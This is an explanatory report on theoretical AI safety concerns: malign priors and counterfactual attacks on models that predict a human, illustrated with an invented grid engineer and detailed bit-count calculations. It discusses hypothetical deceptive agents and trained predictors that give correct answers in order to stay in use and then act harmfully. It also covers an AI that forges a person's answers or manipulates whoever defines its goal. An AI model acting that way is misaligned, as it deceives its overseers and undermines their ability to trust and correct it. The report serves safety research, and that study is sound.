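# Counterfactual attacks and malign priors in predictive models of humans

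## What it means to use a prediction in place of a person

A predictive model of a human is a computer system that assigns probabilities to what a particular person will say or do. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) use such a model in place of the person. Engineers record the person's decisions, fit a model to the recording, and then act on the model's answers without consulting the person. These proposals assume that an accurate prediction of a trustworthy person is safe to act on. AI safety researchers have described two ways this assumption could fail. A malign prior leads the predictor to explain the recording with a hypothesis that contains agents with their own aims, and those agents control the later predictions. In a counterfactual attack, agents who exist only in a hypothetical situation steer the model's answer to a question about that situation. Both concerns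 come mostly from theory, and researchers disagree about how likely either one is.

### Reasons to predict a person

Organisations already trust experienced people with dangerous decisions, but such people are few and work slowly. A model of one such person could answer thousands of questions in the time she needs for one, and many copies of it could run at once.

Another motive is that it is hard to write down what people want. The essay *Indirect decision theory* starts from the observation that a person's preferences probably have no simple specification, and that the person could not state one anyway. It therefore defines the value of a possible world as how good the person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) turned a proposal of this kind into a precise goal for an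 AI system. He did not think it was an adequate solution, but he knew of no earlier precise goal that avoided obviously terrible consequences.

Predicting people may also be a safer way to get useful work from a model. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should itself be aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a strong version of this claim against six objections. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*,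 likewise recommend using language models to predict useful work by humans rather than by AI systems, whose output may be unsafe. They regard this as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models, but warn of potentially fatal problems.

Imitation also has limits. The 2018 agenda notes that the data must come from experts and that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. Some plans try to do better by combining many predictions of a person. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano discusses schemes in which a predicted human answers questions with help from further predictions of the same human. Such a scheme can be no more capable than its underlying predictor, and he leaves open whether its answers would still reflect the human's judgement.

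### An invented example: Ana and the power grid

Suppose an engineer named Ana works for a power grid operator. She is asked whether to approve proposed changes, such as switching a line back on after a repair or sending more current through a transformer, and she answers yes or no. She answers a million of these questions. At one a minute for eight hours a day, that takes her 2,083 working days, or more than eight years. The operator then fits a model to her answers and lets the model approve changes on its own.

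The *predictor* is the system that assigns probabilities to Ana's next answer, and the *record* is the stored questions and answers. A *hypothesis* is one complete candidate explanation of the record that also predicts its continuation, such as the crude "Ana approves every change that leaves all lines below their rated load". While Ana is still answering, the predictor receives her real answer after each prediction. This is *feedback*, and a hypothesis that gave her answer a low probability loses weight. Feedback ends when the predictor replaces Ana, because nobody asks her any more.

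### How bits become odds

The predictor needs a starting weight for each hypothesis, called its *prior*, before it sees any of the record. The hypothesis's weight after the record is taken into account is its *posterior*. One common rule gives simpler hypotheses a larger prior and measures simplicity by *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that states the hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis of length ℓ has a prior proportional to 2^(−ℓ). If one hypothesis is ten bits longer than another, its prior is 1,024 times smaller.

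Evidence then multiplies the odds. For two hypotheses A and B,

posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (probability of the record under A ÷ probability of the record under B).

Suppose that under one hypothesis, Load, Ana approves a change whenever every line stays below its rated load. Under a second, Load-and-Storm, she follows the same rule but refuses every change during a storm warning. Load takes 200 bits to state and Load-and-Storm takes 220, so the prior odds favour Load by 2^20 (1,048,576) to 1. Each hypothesis assigns 99% probability to the answer its rule implies and 1% to a slip.

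On calm days the two rules imply the same answers with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many calm-day questions Ana answers. Then a storm warning comes, and Ana refuses a change that would have left every line below its rating. That refusal had a probability of 1% under Load and 99% under Load-and-Storm, so the odds shift toward Load-and-Storm by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits.

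| Refusals of this kind in the record | Odds of Load to Load-and-Storm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 1 | 10,592 to 1 |
| 2 | 107 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 92 |

Four informative answers overturn a prior of a million to one, and the whole record can supply far more evidence. A hypothesis that gives 99% to Ana's usual answer gains more than 900,000 bits over a million questions compared with the hypothesis that she tosses a coin, even if one answer in a hundred is a slip. That gain far outweighs a few thousand bits of extra description.

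The calm days matter more for safety, though. Suppose a hypothesis matches Load-and-Storm on all million recorded questions, differs from it only after Ana has stopped answering, and needs ten more bits to state. It starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of Load-and-Storm, and neither the million answers nor a longer record of the same kind would reduce that share.

The calculation so far compares two hypotheses that somebody picked. The *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on the theory of induction, includes every program. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, the probability of a string of symbols is the sum of the weights of all programs that print it:

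P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p that prints x.

To predict what follows 0101, one compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011 and rescales them to add up to one. The weights depend on description length alone and ignore how long a program runs, which gives "simple" an unfamiliar meaning. The essay lists four kinds of program that could all predict what a person types. Applied to Ana, they would be:

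- a program that simulates Ana and her control room;
- a program that simulates the whole Earth and reads off her answers;
- a program that simulates the universe from its beginning and reads off her answers;
- a program that simulates some other universe, whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours and Ana in it.

A program that simulates the universe takes vastly more computation to run than one that simulates a control room, but it may be shorter, because the starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits to state than the contents of a room on a particular day. However, the program that simulates the universe also needs many additional bits to pick out Ana.

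No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, but its failures may still matter. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) concedes that prediction from the universal prior is an unrealistic algorithm, but treats it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. The paper argues that if something goes wrong in that ideal case, people should be wary of the same problem as real systems reason more carefully. This is a reason for caution, but real networks may not have the problem, because they have limited computing time and may never represent the hypotheses that cause it.

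### The two failures

In the program that simulates another universe, the inhabitants may be able to control what the program prints. They could work out that a predictor elsewhere relies on its output, copy Ana's answers throughout the record, and then approve a change that Ana would have refused. *Simulating agents* are agents inside a hypothesis who work out what the predictor is predicting and choose their outputs to influence whoever relies on the predictor. The literature often calls them "consequentialists". A *malign hypothesis* fits the record well, but simulating agents choose its later predictions for their own ends. A *malign prior* gives such hypotheses enough weight to change decisions.

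Christiano warned of related problems in December 2011, in *Hazards for formal specifications*, but most later discussion goes back to a fuller argument he published in 2016. Cohen and Hutter call it the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might have arranged everything he observed. They reject it because they think simpler hypotheses without simulating agents would outweigh the malign ones. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a different doubt, that if a sound method of inference takes the simulating agents seriously, people should too, and no attack has taken place. Its author once held this view but later moved away from it somewhat.

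A counterfactual attack can happen even if the model makes no mistake about the record. It begins with a *counterfactual query*, a question about what the person would do in a situation that will not occur, so nobody can check the answer. Suppose the operator asks the model what Ana would say if a complete and flawless redesign of the continent's grid were on her desk tomorrow. No human team could finish one by then. The most likely explanation might therefore be that a powerful AI wrote the design and deceived Ana about its purpose. The model would then accurately predict that Ana, having been deceived, would approve it.

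Hubinger and colleagues describe this danger for a model asked to predict a full solution to the problem of AI alignment appearing today. Such a solution is so unlikely that the model might infer that a malign superintelligence had tricked everyone. They add that the model might instead infer a harmless explanation, such as a world where alignment research is further along, and that this possibility limits how strange the predictions can become.

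The phrase "counterfactual attack" has no settled definition. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses it as the name of a method for explaining how a system classifies images. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* deals with attackers who copy a commercial model by exploiting its "counterfactual explanations", which describe how an input would have to differ to get another result. From here on, this report uses the phrase differently, to mean the manipulation of a prediction by agents who exist only in a hypothetical situation that the predictor models.

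### Ordinary errors, human faults and acquired goals

A model of Ana could also do harm through ordinary error. If the record contains few questions about a rare type of transformer, the model may guess badly when asked about one. Such an error can still be serious, since one mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) observe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. But no agent selected the mistake for its effects, and adding more questions about that type of transformer to the record would make such mistakes rarer. Simulating agents could answer all the added questions correctly and still give a harmful answer later.

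An accurate model can also reproduce Ana's mistakes. If she approves changes carelessly at the end of a long shift, the model does the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this problem for systems trained on human text in general, which may absorb malicious behaviour and human drives such as power-seeking along with language and reasoning. Since the prediction is accurate in this case, the remedy is to choose a better person or correct her record. In the two failures above, the output would be unsafe even if Ana's judgement were excellent.

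A malign hypothesis is most easily confused with a trained system that acquires a goal of its own. Training might produce an agent that predicts Ana well only because good predictions keep it in use, and that behaves differently once it runs the grid. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether training has produced a predictor or a deceptive agent posing as one, and they treat this separately from the question of how to use a true predictor safely. Cohen and Hutter likewise answer the argument about deceptive agents separately from the Cartesian Demon Argument.

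An acquired goal belongs to the trained system, whereas the goals in a malign hypothesis belong to agents that the predictor represents to explain its data. The two may be hard to tell apart from the outside, since both can produce a million correct answers followed by a harmful one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a further possibility, in which an agent starts other optimising processes as subroutines, perhaps unintentionally, and these pursue goals that conflict with its own. Such a subroutine is part of how the system works, so its goal counts as acquired even if the system was meant only to predict.

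### The steps of the task

Replacing Ana with a prediction of Ana involves six steps, and the two failures enter at different points.

1. Specify the person. The operator must state exactly whose behaviour the model should predict. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a model trained on camera images predicts what the camera shows, which can differ from what happened in front of it. A model of Ana likewise predicts whatever the logging software stores under her name.
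2. Choose a prior. This decides how much weight a malign hypothesis has at the start, relative to an honest explanation of the same answers.
3. Test the model against recorded answers that played no part in fitting it. Such a test exposes ordinary errors, but it cannot separate two hypotheses that differ only after the record ends.
4. Build a version that a computer can run. A trained network replaces the ideal predictor, and acquired goals become a possibility.
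5. Query the model. Routine questions resemble the record, while counterfactual queries may call up situations with hostile agents in them.
6. Limit the use of the answers. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and spends the remaining probability on asking the human demonstrator, whom it consults less and less often as it learns. For the grid, this would mean that Ana stays on call.

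## Specifying whose behaviour is to be predicted

Predicting Ana's behaviour requires first specifying who Ana is. Engineers who work near her need only her name, but a formal goal for an AI has to identify her by mathematics alone. Christiano's 2012 proposal defines a person as the simplest program that reproduces her recorded behaviour. A later proposal by Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, identifies a file on the person's computer and considers what she would have written if the file had been different. Both rely on a prior to determine what the definition refers to, so with a bad prior the definition could pick out the wrong person, or something that is not a person at all.

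### Christiano's 2012 proposal

The proposal is a form of indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's values indirectly. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano made this precise in four steps:

1. Put a person in a closed setting, and record what reaches her and what she does in response.
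2. Define the person as the simplest model that fits those inputs and outputs.
3. Place that model in an imagined environment with ample time and very powerful computers.
4. Use whatever the model finally outputs as the AI's goal.

In a later reply in the thread *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano called the last two steps "explicit" extrapolation, because they involve looking at what a person would actually do in favourable conditions. He thought this part was probably more important. He added that other work had mostly superseded the modelling step, and that the closed setting had never really been necessary.

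This approach is attractive because the designers can leave hard philosophical questions to someone with more time to think. Christiano also thought a precise definition would let critics state their objections precisely.

Nobody has to carry out steps 3 and 4. The AI only needs to make good guesses about the output, much as a programmer doesn't need to run a program that adds two even numbers to know that it will print an even number. One critic worried that good guesses might in practice take so much computation that the AI would consume enormous resources.

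Christiano expected the output to be a single number rather than a list of instructions. The imagined Ana might write a program that computes the history of the real world, including the AI's actions, and scores that history. The AI would then act to make the score high.

The definition uses Ana's output because her values cannot be inferred from her behaviour. If she approves a risky change, she may care little about blackouts, or care a great deal and have misjudged the risk. Many combinations of goals and mistakes produce the same behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations does not identify the right one. The simplest model of Ana also might not contain a separate part that represents what she wants. Christiano's proposal avoids this problem by letting the modelled person state the goal herself. He also advised against extracting values directly from a definition of a mind, and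 preferred indirect targets such as "do whatever it is that people want", which he considered much less fragile.

### How much behaviour identifies a person

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argued that the fragility of minds makes it easier to specify a person correctly. If a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions, a few observations are enough to reject it. He was responding to the common objection that a small error in a simulated brain might produce nonsense, which suggests that specifying a person correctly is very hard.

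His reply works for errors that affect the recorded behaviour, so the contents of the record matter a great deal. Ana's million yes-or-no answers would be a poor choice for his proposal. The Load-and-Storm rule takes 220 bits, and listing which answers were slips, about 10,000 of them, takes about 81,000 more. A program of roughly ten kilobytes could therefore reproduce every answer she gave, but it would be useless in step 3, because a rule about line ratings and storm warnings can't reflect on ethics for a thousand years. To identify a mind, the record would need behaviour that no short rule can reproduce, such as long arguments on unfamiliar subjects.

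### The hazards of December 2011

Christiano described several ways a definition by simplicity could pick out the wrong thing four months before he published the proposal. For example, if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program might be one that computes the whole universe and reads off Ana's answers. This program would predict her perfectly but wouldn't isolate her. The questions she received are already part of the history it computes, so there is no obvious way to give her a new question or move her into an imagined room full of computers.

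Another hazard is that someone with far more computing power could simulate Ana. They could predict what she will say and, if they can also alter her surroundings, decide the result of the experiment without her noticing. The shortest program that fits the record might then describe the simulator, whose later outputs need not resemble anything the real Ana would say. Christiano also considered agents who realise that others are trying to model them and adjust their behaviour to influence the result. Whether a program describing the simulator could be shorter than one that models Ana directly depends on the prior, which the next section discusses.

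A different measure of simplicity may remove one of these hazards and leave the others. For example, penalising long computations counts against a program that simulates the universe, but it does not stop a simulator from tampering with a small simulation that needs little computation.

### Could the AI influence the person who defines its goal?

In a 2012 discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, one commenter feared that the AI could make the imagined person choose a goal that is easy to maximise. She exists only in a mathematical definition, so the AI cannot send her a message or threaten her. But she may reason about what the AI will do, and her output would then depend on the AI's behaviour. The commenter called this acausal control, and on further thought considered this problem a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of output the imagined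 person produces.

Suppose the imagined Ana tests a draft goal by simulating the AI that will receive it. An AI that foresees the test could behave well only when the draft is easy to satisfy. Ana would see good results from the easy drafts and bad results from the others, so she might pick an easy one.

Another participant replied that the AI has no control over a process that does not consult it, so the process should take no input and give its output blindly. The imagined researchers should also not run the AI inside their environment, just as they should not run any other unsafe AI there. On this view, acausal control adds no new problem. Christiano only partly agreed, because he expected the researchers to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, as that is how they would control it.

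The reply removes the direct route, but it makes safety depend on the imagined researchers' good judgement. Anyone who chooses an instruction has a reason to consider how the recipient will carry it out. The researchers must therefore either predict the AI, which gives its policy some influence over them, or choose a goal without checking what the AI would do with it.

A follow-up post, *an argument against indirect normativity*, announced another objection and reported that Christiano had agreed it was serious. The post did not spell out the argument because LessWrong forbade discussion of "basilisks", imagined agents that threaten people who reason about them. One reply warned that a distant agent could use blackmail to take control of an AI not designed to resist blackmail. Another said the imagined researchers could protect themselves by refusing to bargain until they understood bargaining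 well enough.

### Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval

Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, does not require a separate model of the person. Leake describes it through a conversation between fictional characters in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. With Ana as the person, QACI would work as follows.

A computer generates a large file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, which Leake calls a "blob", and Ana opens it immediately. She has agreed that if the file ever contains a question, she will spend the following week on it and save her answer in a recognisable form. In reality, she sees only noise. The operator launches the AI only after that week has ended. The AI's goal refers to the answer Ana would have saved if the file had contained a particular question.

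Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, turn this into mathematics. They consider every universe that a program could compute, and they look in each one for a moment at which the file exists. A program f splits the state of the world w at that moment into the file b and everything else, t. A program g puts a world back together with a different file b′ of the same length:

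f(w) = (b, t)  and  g(b′, t) = w′.

For any replacement file b′, running f on the new world w′ must return b′ and the same t. A pair of programs gets more weight if it is simple and runs quickly, and if the altered worlds share most of their past with the original. These conditions favour programs that change the file and little else.

To ask a question, one writes it into b′, fills the rest of the file with zeros, and looks for Ana's answer in the future of w′. An answer counts only if it carries a signature, a long code computed from the answer and the question together, which is very unlikely to turn up by accident. Without this condition, the search would return whatever short string is easiest to find. An AI that appears later in that future could still forge signed answers and spread them everywhere, so Leake and Persson accept only the matches closest in time, hoping that Ana's own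 answer comes first.

The opening question, fixed in advance, is how to score actions well. Ana can answer with a mathematical expression that contains another QACI question, such as "here are my notes so far; please continue". Another imagined Ana then works on the notes for a week, and so on until the work is done. The last Ana returns a function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI makes its best guess at a high-scoring action, outputs it and stops.

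This arrangement prevents one way the AI could influence the person who defines its goal. The AI doesn't write the questions, so it cannot phrase one to manipulate Ana, and her week ended before the AI was launched. However, the problem returns if an imagined Ana starts to simulate the AI.

Long chains of questions are also riskier. If each imagined week has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a chain of a million weeks has about a 63% chance of at least one failure. Leake proposes asking many copies of Ana in parallel, so that the others can carry on if a truck hits one of them. Copies help with independent accidents like this, but they protect less well against a hostile AI launched by somebody in an imagined week. The AI might realise that it is inside a QACI question and replace Ana's answer with its own. It could also attack the copies. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem.

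### What each proposal assumes about the prior

Christiano's definition uses only the simplest model that fits the record and ignores the rest, so a malign model of Ana that is one bit shorter than the honest one would determine the AI's entire goal. The prior must therefore rank the honest model first among all programs that fit the record. That model must also behave like Ana in an environment unlike anything in the record, where no observation can correct it. Participants in the 2012 discussion noticed that the AI needs a prior for its own beliefs too. An AI that reasons from a universal prior might conclude that it lives in a simulation whose operator has perverse motives, and might then misjudge what the imagined Ana would output.

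QACI doesn't need a short description of Ana's mind. Its hypotheses are programs that compute a whole universe. Such programs were a problem for Christiano's definition, but they suit QACI because Ana can stay inside her world while only the file changes. Instead, the prior has to favour universes like ours and ordinary ways of finding the file in them. To help with this, Leake and Persson add two large collections of data about our world, such as a copy of Wikipedia, one produced before the file and the other after it.

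Unlike the universal prior, their suggested prior also penalises long computations. Each extra bit in a universe's starting state divides its weight by about four, and each doubling of the number of steps needed to reach a given moment does roughly the same. The time penalty is mild, because a history that takes 1,024 times as many steps loses only as much weight as it would from ten extra bits.

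QACI also combines many hypotheses, and in the simplest version the AI averages the scores they produce. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, malign hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.001 can change the ranking of two actions only if the honest scores differ by about 0.001 or less. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* expresses the hope that correct ways of finding the file and the answer will outweigh the failures. Averaging should work well against failures that cause random errors. Leake is more worried about hostile superintelligences elsewhere that forge the file, since their errors would all shift the scores in the same direction. For these cases, the dialogue suggests a bargaining rule that resists threats.

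A long random file may not protect Ana from such forgers. If quantum events produce every possible file somewhere, hostile agents elsewhere could produce hers too. Only a tiny fraction of our own universe's branches contain that exact file, so its improbability counts against the real Ana as well as the forgers. Leake asks for someone who knows more physics to examine this possibility.

In a separate post, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake calls malignancy in the prior a crux of designing an AI's goal. Leake says the prior must give some weight to hypotheses that would cooperate with the real user and not too much to hostile ones, but it need not include a perfect model of the user. Leake's tentative alternative assigns probabilities to what the user believes instead of weighting programs that might generate her behaviour. The user would state some of her beliefs, and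 the AI would infer others by assuming that she is mostly but not perfectly consistent. The mathematics is only a sketch, and Leake worries that the rules for inferring beliefs may bring back a prior over programs in another form. A commenter asked what would happen if the user unknowingly made a basic mistake in her statements, and the post has no worked-out answer.

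## Choosing a prior: how a malign hypothesis could outweigh the true one

Christiano's definition of a person and Leake's QACI both need a prior that favours an honest account of Ana. In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior may not favour one when people use it for important decisions. Some very short programs compute universes in which intelligent agents evolve, and those agents would have a motive to reproduce Ana's answers and later mislead whoever relies on the predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with examples and rough numbers. The argument depends on how the description lengths of the malign and true hypotheses compare. Nobody knows these lengths, and a difference of a few bits would change the result.

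### Christiano's argument

Christiano imagined people connecting a camera to an AI, collecting its output as a string of bits, and using the universal prior to predict later bits before making economically significant decisions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case closer to Ana's. A person will think for a year in a sealed room and then produce some bits, and other people use the predictor to forecast those bits in advance.

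With Ana's answers in place of the camera, Christiano's argument has five premises:

1. Simple programs can contain universes with agents. Such a program needs only some laws of physics and a starting state. If it runs for long enough, life may evolve and spread through most of the universe it computes. Christiano expected that Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers, could probably do this with only two to four internal states.
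2. Some of these agents learn that their universe is simple. They then know that programs which compute it have a large weight in the universal prior, so their own behaviour affects the prior's predictions.
3. They find the channels from which a string would most simply be read. A program that computes a universe must also state which part of it to print. In a universe made of cells on a grid, a short rule might print the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. The agents work out which rules are short and take control of those cells.
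4. They predict the sequences that matter to users of the prior. They search other universes for people who base important decisions on it, choose one such case at random, and write the data those people will see into the channel. Their choice favours decisions they care about and users whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe a large weight.
5. They predict well until they reach a decision worth changing. Every correct answer keeps their program among those that fit the record. At the chosen moment they print something else.

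Christiano concluded that simulating agents would probably make up the largest part of the universal prior, perhaps by far, whenever people used it for a meaningful decision.

Xu illustrates the third premise with our own universe. One program in the universal prior simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100 onwards, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, so agents who wanted influence would look for shorter rules. They could also use many channels at once and set aside only small regions of space for them.

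The argument does not require every civilisation to attempt this. Christiano pointed out that a one-in-a-thousand chance that a civilisation does so penalises the malign hypothesis by only about ten bits. But the third and fourth premises are demanding, because the agents must gain control of a channel they cannot observe and work out what a predictor in another universe is doing. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer program can calculate the universal prior, so agents inside a program could not simulate anyone who really uses it. The next section examines these difficulties.

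Christiano also gave a mathematical reason to expect the agents to predict well. He considered all the sequences that people anywhere feed into such a predictor before an important decision, weighted by importance. If the agents' probabilities match this distribution, no other probabilities can achieve a higher average log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens). The agents' combined weight, averaged over all these cases, can therefore only increase as data arrives. This doesn't guarantee that it will increase on Ana's record.

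### Why the shortest program may take a detour

The simplest way to predict Ana might involve an unrelated universe, strange as that seems. Xu uses an invented programming language called python^10 to explain how this can happen. It works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter or digit ten times in a row unless it is inside quotation marks.

Python has a command, exec, that takes text in quotation marks and runs it as a program. A python^10 programmer can therefore type each letter of exec ten times and put an ordinary Python program after it in quotation marks. Even a program that only prints "Hello, world!" takes 66 characters this way, against 67 when written directly. A program with a thousand letters of code would need 10,000 letters if written directly, but little more than a thousand with exec.

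Nearly every shortest program in python^10 therefore works by running ordinary Python. If the designers had built a security feature into python^10 that Python lacks, those programs would not have it. Similarly, the shortest program that prints Ana's answers might work by simulating another universe, whose inhabitants could then affect the output.

Xu considers four candidate programs for predicting what a person types. He thinks the shortest honest one could be the simulation of our whole universe, although he expects its instructions for finding the typing to be very complicated. The program that simulates a different universe can outweigh it only if that universe is simpler than ours or its inhabitants make the typing easier to find.

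### What it costs to find Ana's keystrokes

An honest program that computes our universe produces a history in which Ana's answers are a tiny part. Choosing one planet out of 10^24 takes about 80 bits. The program must then find Ana's computer, start reading when her record starts, and translate electrical signals into yes and no.

A malign hypothesis also has to locate the channel that the agents control. But the agents want the predictor to find their hypothesis, so they can put Ana's answers where a short rule is enough to locate them, whereas nobody placed Ana's computer in our universe to make it easy to locate.

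The agents' hypothesis may also need fewer bits to specify Ana's location. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes that, under the universal prior, a string of observations could come from inside a star or a dust cloud. The true hypothesis has to rule out such places explicitly. Agents who want to influence decisions ignore them anyway, because nobody there makes decisions. If only one planet in a billion has decision makers, this saves about 30 bits. The essay leaves open whether such savings exceed the bits needed to describe the agents' universe.

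A reviewer of Xu's essay regards these savings as the core of the problem. The reviewer thinks the problem is not specific to the universal prior and would affect any powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs. Such a predictor needs "bridge rules", which connect a description of the world to the data it receives, and malign hypotheses need fewer bits for them. The predictor would also have to be able to reason about which simple universes contain civilisations and what those civilisations want. This does not settle whether a predictor that came to believe it was in a simulation would be mistaken.

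### An example with 1,600 bits

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a comment in which Wei Dai divides each hypothesis into laws of physics, initial conditions and a pointer to the observer. For simplicity, he assumes that the agents' universe has the same laws as ours but different initial conditions. In the rival hypotheses, the pointer locates the agents' copy of Ana's answers. The following numbers are invented.

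| Part of the description | True hypothesis | Shorter rival | Longer rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Initial conditions | 200 bits | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Location of the keystrokes | 400 bits | 397 bits | 403 bits |
| Total | 1,600 bits | 1,597 bits | 1,603 bits |
| Odds of the rival to the true hypothesis | | 8 to 1 | 1 to 8 |

A three-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of 2^3, or eight. Both hypotheses predict Ana's recorded answers equally well, so the odds stay the same after a million answers.

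Suppose the operator asks about a dangerous change that Ana would refuse. The true hypothesis gives a 1% probability that she approves it, and the rival gives 99%. If the rival has 1,597 bits, the predictor's overall probability of approval is 88%. If the rival has 1,603 bits, it is 12%. A difference of six bits, less than computers normally use to store one letter, therefore determines whether an operator who acts on the likelier answer makes the dangerous change.

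The agents must also predict Ana almost as accurately as the true hypothesis does. Suppose they gave her usual answer a probability of 98% when the correct figure was 99%. They would lose about 0.0045 bits per question on average, or about 4,500 bits over a million questions. A rival with a three-bit advantage would then have practically no weight. The agents could avoid this loss by simulating Ana's world in full detail, but a rough statistical model of her would not be accurate enough.

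Malign hypotheses can together outweigh the true one even if each is longer than it. For example, 1,024 rivals of 1,610 bits each have the same combined weight as one hypothesis of 1,600 bits. Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of our world. If each simulated Ana were as easy to locate as the real one, the simulations would together outweigh the true hypothesis by a trillion to one. But there can also be many honest programs, so their weights must be added up too. Rival agents with different aims may also give different answers, which would cancel part of their influence.

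### How agents in a simpler universe could save bits

The agents' universe might have much simpler physics than ours, so describing it could take far fewer than the 1,200 bits that our universe's laws and initial conditions take up in the example. But the hypothesis must also contain enough information to determine that the agents print Ana's sequence rather than any of the huge number of others they could print.

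Suppose that it takes A bits to state the agents' universe and the channel. If the agents chose among all sequences in proportion to their weight in the universal prior, selecting Ana's sequence would take another 1,600 bits, the same as under the true hypothesis. The rival would then always be longer by A bits. But the agents can ignore sequences that do not interest them. If the sequences they care about make up only one part in 2^S of the total weight, each of these becomes 2^S times more likely, which saves S bits:

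length of the rival = A + 1,600 − S.

The rival is shorter than the true hypothesis if S is greater than A. The agents therefore gain by limiting accurate predictions to cases that benefit them. As Xu observes, no method of prediction can beat the universal prior across all possible strings, but the agents don't need to, because they can accept bad predictions wherever nobody uses the prior to make decisions.

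One way to shorten a malign hypothesis's description is through the choice of programming language. Description length depends on the language, so there are many versions of the universal prior, each based on a different universal Turing machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes this as a well-known problem with the approach. A common response is that the versions converge as more data arrives, but this gives little protection here because a malign hypothesis and the true one can agree on all the data so far.

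Agents can therefore concentrate on users whose language happens to describe the agents' universe briefly. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version, which would save 20 to 30 bits. He writes that people sometimes call this saving the "anthropic update". He also makes what he calls a conservative guess that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which would save another ten bits.

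### Xu's estimates of description length

Xu estimates the program length needed to specify a universe with agents from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a simple rule decides whether each cell is alive or dead at the next step. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu uses the shortest version because agents would target users whose programming language allows a short program for the agents' universe.

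The program also needs a starting pattern. Some patterns of ten living cells grow forever, and in a related game a pattern of 12 cells can copy itself. Xu supposes that an eight-by-eight pattern of cells, which takes eight bytes to state, could eventually give rise to intelligent life. He allows two more bytes for a rule that reads one cell at very long intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

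Only the sizes of the Game of Life programs come from code people have written. The size of the starting pattern is a guess by someone who says he is not an expert, and nobody has shown that such a small pattern would produce intelligent life. The total range, the fraction of universes with a suitable language and the fraction of important decisions are also guesses.

Xu compares his 10 to 1,000 bytes with the information in the observed data. He argues that before an important decision, the data will show that somebody is using the universal prior, which version it is, and that the decision matters. He estimates that this information takes up at least a million bytes, and infers that any program that fits the data must be at least that long. A malign hypothesis would then have almost a million bytes left to describe a universe whose agents want to influence this decision. Xu concedes that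 the reasoning has some "cart-horse issues".

The comparison is misleading if the record can be compressed, because a long record can have a short description. In the example, the true hypothesis needs only 1,600 bits (200 bytes), however much data it explains. If the record also contains a million bytes of random noise, the true hypothesis and the rival both need those bytes to reproduce it, and neither can use them for anything else. The rival has to be compared with the shortest honest hypothesis, and the size of the record is a poor guide to that hypothesis's length.

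With Xu's other figures, the formula above gives the agents' hypothesis less weight than the true one. His range for the universe and channel corresponds to an A of 80 to 8,000 bits, and his two fractions give an S of 30 to 40 bits. Even when A is 80 bits, the rival is 40 to 50 bits longer than the true hypothesis, so the odds against it are at least a trillion to one.

The agents might save more bits by considering only sequences that somebody feeds into such a predictor. If those sequences held only one part in a quadrillion of the total weight, S would rise by another 50 bits. With the smallest universe, the rival would then be between zero and ten bits shorter than the true hypothesis.

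Christiano thought it plausible that, once people use the prior for something interesting, the part of it that contains agents has a weight of more than one in a million or one in a billion. A would then be at most 20 to 30 bits. Combined with Xu's fractions, this makes the rival between 0 and 20 bits shorter than the true hypothesis. The two writers' guesses about A therefore lead to opposite conclusions, and no experiment could show which is closer to the truth.

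Xu adds that the argument needs only one suitable universe to exist. Most simple universes might contain no agents, or agents with no interest in ours. It would be enough if one universe had interested agents and were simple compared with the other programs that predict Ana equally well.

### Could an honest program make the same savings?

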